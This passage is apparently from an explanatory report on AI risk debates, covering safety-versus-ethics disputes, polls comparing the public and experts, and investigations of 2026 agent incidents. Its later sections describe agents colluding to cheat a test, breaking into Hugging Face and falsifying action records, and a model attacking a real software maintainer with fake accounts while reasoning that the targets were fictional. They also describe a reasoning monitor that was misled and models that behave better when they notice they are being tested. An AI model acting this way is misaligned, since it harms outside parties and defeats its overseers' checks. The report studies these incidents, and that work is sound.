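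The dispute over whether to work inside AI companies is more personal. Christiano says he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by sitting on its board, and he wants outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, thinks people who help scale its models are doing wrong. The two may not disagree much about Christiano's role, since a board member on the safety committee can press for delay, while a researcher who improves a model has little say over how quickly the company uses it.

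Christiano's earlier career shows why safety work is hard to separate from commercial AI development. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method makes models better behaved, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race he now wants to slow.

### The case for putting present harms first

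Critics who focus on AI's present harms think much of this debate is misdirected. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, points out that AI already threatens or damages the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster. She argues that if society acts only when a danger reaches everyone, it implies that threats to these people "don’t matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world" (*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*). Writers on the global South similarly accuse wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

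Someone could accept a 5% risk of extinction and still raise this objection, on the grounds that it is unfair to ask people who are being harmed today to wait. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this "deferred justice". The victims of present harms are also identifiable, and regulators often know what would help them, whereas nobody knows whether a given alignment project will reduce the risk of extinction.

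Other critics think the talk of doom protects the companies. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for investigating the industry's harms, says executives describe "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation. She thinks they are trying to avoid liability under existing laws (Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

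Researchers have tested part of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In one experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

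That is good evidence about what readers think after seeing a few headlines. But the critics are mainly concerned with money, staff and lawmakers' time, which can't be spent on two problems at once even if a person can worry about both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown and ethics organisations have continued to receive funding. However, those organisations might have received even more if nobody had been discussing extinction.

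Academic research shows little sign that either AI safety or AI ethics has crowded out the other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. The similar counts don't imply equal budgets. The two groups mostly work separately, with more than four in five collaborations staying within one group.

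### Whether the same oversight can serve both

Many safety advocates reply that nobody has to choose. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront extinction risk while also dealing with misuse and misinformation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field should not sharply distinguish catastrophic harms from others.

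The reply is strongest for measures that reveal what companies and their systems are doing. An inspector with full access to a model can test whether it deceives users and whether it treats job applicants unfairly. A duty to report serious incidents could expose both an agent that broke into another company's computers and a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. In the Delphi study, the experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Both camps can cite that finding to argue for stronger outside oversight.

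Shared oversight still needs priorities. An inspector with 1,000 hours has to decide how many to spend on deception and how many on discrimination. Rules that apply only to frontier models would miss an old, simple program that a benefits office uses to accuse people of fraud, and a pause in training would not help the people already accused. The liability that Gebru wants is a weak defence against extinction, since no one would survive to bring a claim, but it would help the people accused and give companies a reason to prevent many other harms.

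The reply fails most clearly when AI does exactly what its owner wants. A perfectly obedient system would remove the risk of losing control, but a government could use it to watch its citizens and an employer to dismiss half the staff. Better alignment could make both easier. Safety advocates have begun to take this problem more seriously. In the Summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by AI itself.

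## How the public judges the risk, compared with experts

AI can put people out of work even when it does exactly what its owners want, and the American public worries about this much more than AI experts do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, found that 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of the experts.

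Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It recruited the public by drawing home addresses at random. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, and included only US residents. Nobody has a reliable census of AI experts, so Pew could not correct for who chose to reply, and the expert results describe only those who did.

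### Shared worries and separate ones

| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and experts agree about faults in what AI produces but disagree about how it will affect people's work and relationships. They disagree about jobs partly because their forecasts differ, with 64% of the public expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. But experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for them, compared with 33% of the public.

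Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, agrees with the experts on that. He told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. An expert could make the same forecast without much concern, perhaps because they expect drivers to find other work or because their own job isn't at risk from self-driving trucks.

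People are less worried about their own jobs than about the job market. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, but only 30% of employed people feared it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier (TechSpot gives both figures for workers). These answers are compatible, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

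In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI. Axios notes that research suggests a smaller share have actually lost jobs to AI, but the poll also counts people who only know someone who lost a job. If one worker in 200 had lost a job to AI and each young person knew 60 workers, about 26% of young people would know at least one who had, even if nobody exaggerated. Respondents may still be wrong about the cause, because employers don't always give the real reason for cutting staff.

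In Pew's survey, 76% of experts also thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the public, 43% expected AI to harm them and a third were unsure. Both groups could be right about themselves. A machine-learning researcher and a call-centre worker can agree on what AI will be able to do and still expect opposite effects on their own lives.

### Divisions among the experts

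On some questions, male and female experts differed almost as much as experts and the public did. Pew Research Center found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. It also found that the women were much more worried than the men about bias, the misuse of data and inaccurate information, though not about job losses.

The high proportion of men among the experts explains little of the gap between their optimism and the public's. Pew's percentages imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, and had answered as the women experts in the survey did, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

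Where experts work makes the most difference to their views on trust. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies and 59% of the public. University experts therefore trusted companies no more than the public did, even though experts overall were far more enthusiastic about AI.

The groups are similarly divided over copyright. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found that 31% of AI practitioners, but only 4% of the public, thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without consent. They recruited only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, through university email lists, social media and industry contacts. Nearly a third of the public group worked in other parts of the technology industry. The exact percentages are therefore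 unreliable, but the small sample alone can't explain a 27-point gap.

Many people may not think about training data unless asked. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. Participants readily recognised failures they could see in its answers, such as invented facts, but often missed failures by the developer, such as collecting data improperly. The public and experts may agree so closely about inaccurate information because anyone who uses a chatbot can catch its mistakes.

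### How people combine risks and benefits

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, studied how people get from particular risks and benefits to an overall opinion, which Pew's figures don't show. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, using 71 short scenarios that ranged from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood within ten years, risk to the participant, usefulness, and value (how positive or negative the development would be overall).

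The team converted the ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%. The averages were:

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7% | 25.2% |
| Risk | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| Benefit | −5.2% | 15.3% |
| Value | −19.7% | −4.0% |

Even the experts gave the scenarios a slightly negative value on average. That average is weak evidence about AI in general, because it depends on how many unpleasant scenarios the team wrote. The differences between the groups are more informative.

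Brauner and colleagues then used linear regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with several others, to relate each person's value rating to that person's risk and benefit ratings. With percentages written as decimals, they obtained:

- **Public:** value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- **Experts:** value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If two members of the public see the same benefit but one sees 10 points more risk, the first equation predicts that this person will give a value rating 3.6 points lower. For experts, the difference would be about 2 points. Benefit counts about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts.

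The public likes AI less than the experts do because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit. How heavily each group weighs risk and benefit makes almost no difference to the averages. Putting the experts' average ratings for risk and benefit into the public's equation gives a value of about zero, a little higher than the experts' own −4%. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −20%, almost exactly the public's own rating.

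Experts rate AI's value higher than the public does mostly because they see more benefit in it. If members of the public gave risk and benefit the same weights as they do now but saw the same levels of each as experts, their value rating would rise by about 20 points, 14 from the extra benefit and 6 from the lower risk. University College London's comparison of researchers with the British public also found that they disagreed more about benefits than about risks.

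However, the equations can't show what causes what. Someone who already dislikes AI may rate it as both risky and useless for that reason. The public's ratings show some sign of this, since people who saw more risk usually saw less benefit. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would mean that one rating always fell as the other rose. For experts it was only −0.30, so they seem to have judged risk and benefit more separately.

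The survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard is consistent with this, since AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risk and high benefit. People who see both have reason to want AI and strong safeguards.

The German experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. Brauner and colleagues found many of these experts through their own professional networks, and just over half described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. They were mostly men and were younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51. Either their sex or their age could explain part of the gap. The ratings date from 2024 or earlier, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems and before researchers at the leading developers gave their own odds of extinction.

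### Opinion after the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown put AI risk on front pages but had little visible effect on public opinion. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in another Quinnipiac University poll, published under the same title on 30 September.

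Opinion about the speed of AI development barely moved either. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of people in February answered "not sure", whereas almost everyone in September chose one of three speeds.

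Most people who could be persuaded that AI is moving too fast may already have thought so. The public may also have discounted the warnings because of who gave them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A poll that counts how many people are worried also wouldn't show whether those people had become more worried.

Although the average has held steady, Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree. In October 2025, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue. Around the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In the late-September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from five points to 22.

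Some of that growth could come from comparing two pollsters' results, but YouGov's own figures on extinction show the same trend. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Donald Trump called fears of extinction a hoax in September, and many conservatives may have adopted his view.

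However, the parties had begun to move in opposite directions before then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the national figure alone does not show these changes.

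### Agreement and priority

In a widely quoted YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). A poll of 2,064 adults that Politico commissioned in mid-September 2026, after Coxon resigned, led to a similar headline in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

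Pollsters have put the same fear to Americans in several ways:

| When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (registered voters) | 27% |
| September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
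| September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

SmarterArticles says that the September news changed the poll results, but these polls can't establish that. They asked different people different questions, and fear of extinction probably didn't fall by half over the winter and then more than double over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully be "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and might well call that risk moderate, but shouldn't call extinction likely. None of the four questions set a deadline within five years, so none measures near-term risk.

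People can also agree with an alarming statement without giving up anything else, and the same is true when pollsters ask them how important something is. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press's pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. They didn't have to say which should come first. When people have to rank issues, they give AI a much lower priority.

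In the May–June poll of 3,008 registered voters, about 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 25% in the title are voters who thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly. About 2% of voters thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two.

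Roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with 5 to 6% of other voters (about 4 of 73). Rounding makes these figures approximate, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a political priority. Most voters who prioritised AI did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

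Voters showed even less interest in AI when asked an open-ended question. In June, the Napolitan News Service (2026) published a survey that asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. Of these, 34% named the economy and 1% the climate. AI was not a category in the results, although a few of the 6% who gave "other" answers may have mentioned it, and some who said "economy" may have been thinking of AI and jobs. Both polls predate September, so they don't show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority.

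Rankings can mislead too. If AI was not among the 16 national worries in Gallup's survey, nobody could have chosen it. Its absence would then not support SmarterArticles' claim that people don't worry about it. A parent whose rent has just gone up can care a great deal about extinction and still name the cost of living first, so "Don't care" in the title of Jain's piece is also too strong.

People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are given. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 63% of likely voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory standards. A newspaper could report the first result as majority support for a ban, though most of those people apparently wanted only some kind of restraint. The same is true of questions about fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found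 that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

Voters can have sensible reasons to give a serious danger low priority. They use their priorities partly to choose between candidates, and 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Someone who thinks both parties would fail to prevent extinction may reasonably vote on another issue, such as healthcare. People also tend to worry more about bills due this month than about distant dangers.

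Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for most voters until they see its effects, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain cites abortion as an example. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but until the Supreme Court did it, they gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans. If opinion on AI follows the same course, the low priority voters give the issue today would be a poor guide to how they would behave after a disaster.

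### Why worried people still use chatbots

Americans have kept using AI while worrying about it. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. Daily users were about as likely to worry about the technology as other adults. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried, compared with half of all adults, which implies about 51% of people who don't use it daily.

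One explanation is that a person who stops using a chatbot gives up its benefits but barely reduces the danger. Suppose ten million people each save an hour a week with AI, and the developer would slow down only if most of them quit. Someone who quit alone would lose 52 hours a year without slowing the developer, so all ten million might keep using AI even if they all preferred a slower and safer industry. AI companies describe their race with one another in much the same way, although a company's decision to stop would matter far more than one customer's.

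Some people have little choice about using AI. Among employed adults in the Rutgers survey, 44% used AI at work and 31% said their job required it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that work and searching for information were the two most common uses of chatbots. Using AI because a job requires it is very weak evidence of how someone judges the risk of extinction.

People may also be judging different things when they use a chatbot and when they worry about AI. They can check a letter that a chatbot drafts before sending it, while their fears are about future systems. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report on the Rutgers survey, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". Fewer than one in ten people in the survey would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

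So far, people have not relaxed about AI as it has become more familiar. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Yet Gallup (2026) found that Americans, young adults most of all, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that people see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences, and that this opinion did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025.

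## What the 2026 AI agent incidents show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked companies and people that nobody had asked them to attack. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Until then, debates about AI risk had mostly been about forecasts. Now people had the same events to study, but they still disagreed about whether these were ordinary security failures or an early form of losing control of AI.

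### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest attack began during a test of hacking skill. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had a task they could not complete honestly.

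OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages in a software store they all shared. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there, many about ways to cheat.

Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. So they attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and datasets, hoping that material there would reveal how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get round.

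One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents began running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security damage, so the investigation shows that the intrusion was serious but not how much harm it did.

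The agents' motives are fairly clear from their recorded reasoning. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group to cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Some gave up their own chances of passing so that they could run experiments for the others. At least a fifth showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% of the records contain faked entries, which were all small tests as far as METR could tell. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

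Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

### The attack on a software project

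Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked several models to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

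Across 122 runs with several models, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. UK AISI found no real-world harm, and a human rejected the code, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

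Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model sincerely believed this, it may have been confused about the facts but unwilling to hurt anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on.

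After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so an explicit order worked much better than information about the harm. But 12% is a high failure rate for such a plain order, and nobody can list in advance everyone an agent should not attack.

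The model had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers keep. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. However, they had no detailed information about its training and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

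### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The outcome doesn't show why the agent did it, so this case adds little to the argument about motive. The delay matters more, because the officials responsible for the portal didn't know about the failure for roughly three months and couldn't respond to it.

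### How each group reads the incidents

Investors tend to treat such events as a cost. Mark Malek worries about "operational or security failures" like these, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is the kind of liability Harrison Rolfes expected.

AI companies have put more weight on faults they can fix. After the UK incident, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had described three incidents in its own testing as "closer to operational failures". The models in those incidents had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, where they broke into other organisations' systems.

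Anthropic withdrew that description in September after finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays with clearer signs that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as poor isolation. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, and it doesn't regard them as a new kind of misalignment.

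Many safety advocates see the incidents as part of a trend. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". On this view, the next failure may be impossible to recover from.

Sceptics blame the people who ran the tests. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, said that UK AISI itself had "accidentally attacked other companies". He found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that they had internet access and the filters were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's admission that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

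Few people have turned these readings into forecasts, but each implies something about future incidents:

| Reading | How often they happen | How bad they get | What fixes achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business cost (investors) | More often as agents gain access to more systems | Expensive, but companies recover | Smaller losses, where the fix is worth its price |
| A fixable fault (companies) | Less often as training and isolation improve | Several layers of safeguards limit the damage | Fewer incidents, in tests and in ordinary use |
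| Early loss of control (safety advocates) | Perhaps less often in tests, but not elsewhere | Worse as models improve, until one is irreversible | Temporary protection, until models can get round it |
| Human carelessness (sceptics) | Only where people leave a way out | As bad as the systems people connect | Proper isolation ends most incidents |

### Which predictions hold up so far

Carelessness explains how agents could reach real targets. It doesn't explain why some models attacked them and others didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges that tested whether they would attack someone outside the exercise. This is how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

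| Anthropic model | Rate | OpenAI model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, which fits the companies' interpretation. OpenAI's models became more likely to attack as they became more capable, which fits the safety advocates' interpretation better. Some of the low attack rates also reflect limited capability. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, which a stronger model might overcome. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

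The improvement in Claude is hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic thinks the cause is better training, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. UK AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

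Test awareness probably doesn't explain all of Opus 5's improvement over Mythos 5. If Opus 5 were really no safer, attacking 60% of the time when it didn't suspect a test and never when it did, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 1%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of the records for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's own audits, which looked inside the model as well as at its words. Those were different tests, though, and UK AISI's may have been easier to recognise.

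A model that thinks its environment is simulated may attack more readily because it believes no real people are affected, which would distort results in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be against real targets. UK AISI points out that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise regardless of what the model believed.

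Anthropic's simulations show a smaller improvement than UK AISI's. In Anthropic's replica of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. The size of the improvement evidently depends on the test, and neither result measures how often the models attack in ordinary use.

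Another reason for caution about good test results is that Anthropic admits its checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Before these incidents, the company had judged the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. UK AISI later found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before it could finish. Anthropic has since added tests for such behaviour. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the company had also called the final version of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "greatly improved". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

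Safeguards outside the model did better in Anthropic's trials, but not all of them worked. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the company's own incidents. The filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have stopped the three main incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the worst of them because Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. A company that relied on that monitor alone could report a falling number of incidents while the incidents continued.

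It is unclear how often agents do this in general. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, although many of the 141,000 may never have reached the internet. In UK AISI's challenge, the rate for Mythos 5 was one in five. A later scan of 481 million records of many kinds found nothing as serious beyond four known incidents. One of the four happened in January, but Anthropic noticed it only in August, so some of the increase in reported incidents since July must come from companies looking harder.

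UK AISI had no clear sign that the behaviour would occur outside tests, but warned that it "could become more common" as models improve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. One contributing factor already appears in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. An agent that wrongly dismisses a real customer as fictional could do damage even if nobody had set up a careless test.

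So far, companies have been able to recover from the damage, as the investors expected. But the damage an attack does depends partly on luck. In the UK test, a human rejected Mythos 5's code. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the same model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

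In all of these cases, people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening, so none was a loss of control in the strict sense. But they were often slow to find out. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the attacks had gone on for up to three days. Safety advocates can reasonably worry about what a more capable system could do before anyone notices.

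The Hugging Face case supports that worry most strongly. OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other and tried to hide evidence, neither of which Anthropic found in its own incidents. Together they achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. They used these abilities to cheat on a test, and METR found nothing that needs a more sinister motive to explain it. The same abilities would make agents much harder to stop if they were pursuing a more harmful goal.

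METR's investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR wants independent investigators to examine such root causes after serious incidents and says this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without that work, outsiders have little basis for judging OpenAI's fixes. The company's September pause over a model's internet access suggests that it had still not fully solved containment two months after the attack.

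## Whether interests or evidence explain the gap

Investors, AI companies, safety advocates and sceptics drew different lessons from the same incidents in 2026, so the incidents alone can't explain why they judge the risk differently. Their incomes, what they have read, how closely they work with the technology and how they feel about it might all explain the difference. Some of them may also not mean what they say.

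### Financial interest

If people underestimate the dangers of whatever provides their income, those whose income depends on AI should worry about it least. Some survey results fit this prediction. In the University College London (UCL) survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much. In Just Capital's surveys, executives wanted to spend less on safety than the public did.

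Severin Field's survey of 111 people trained in machine learning, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives weaker support. Field asked how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
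| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

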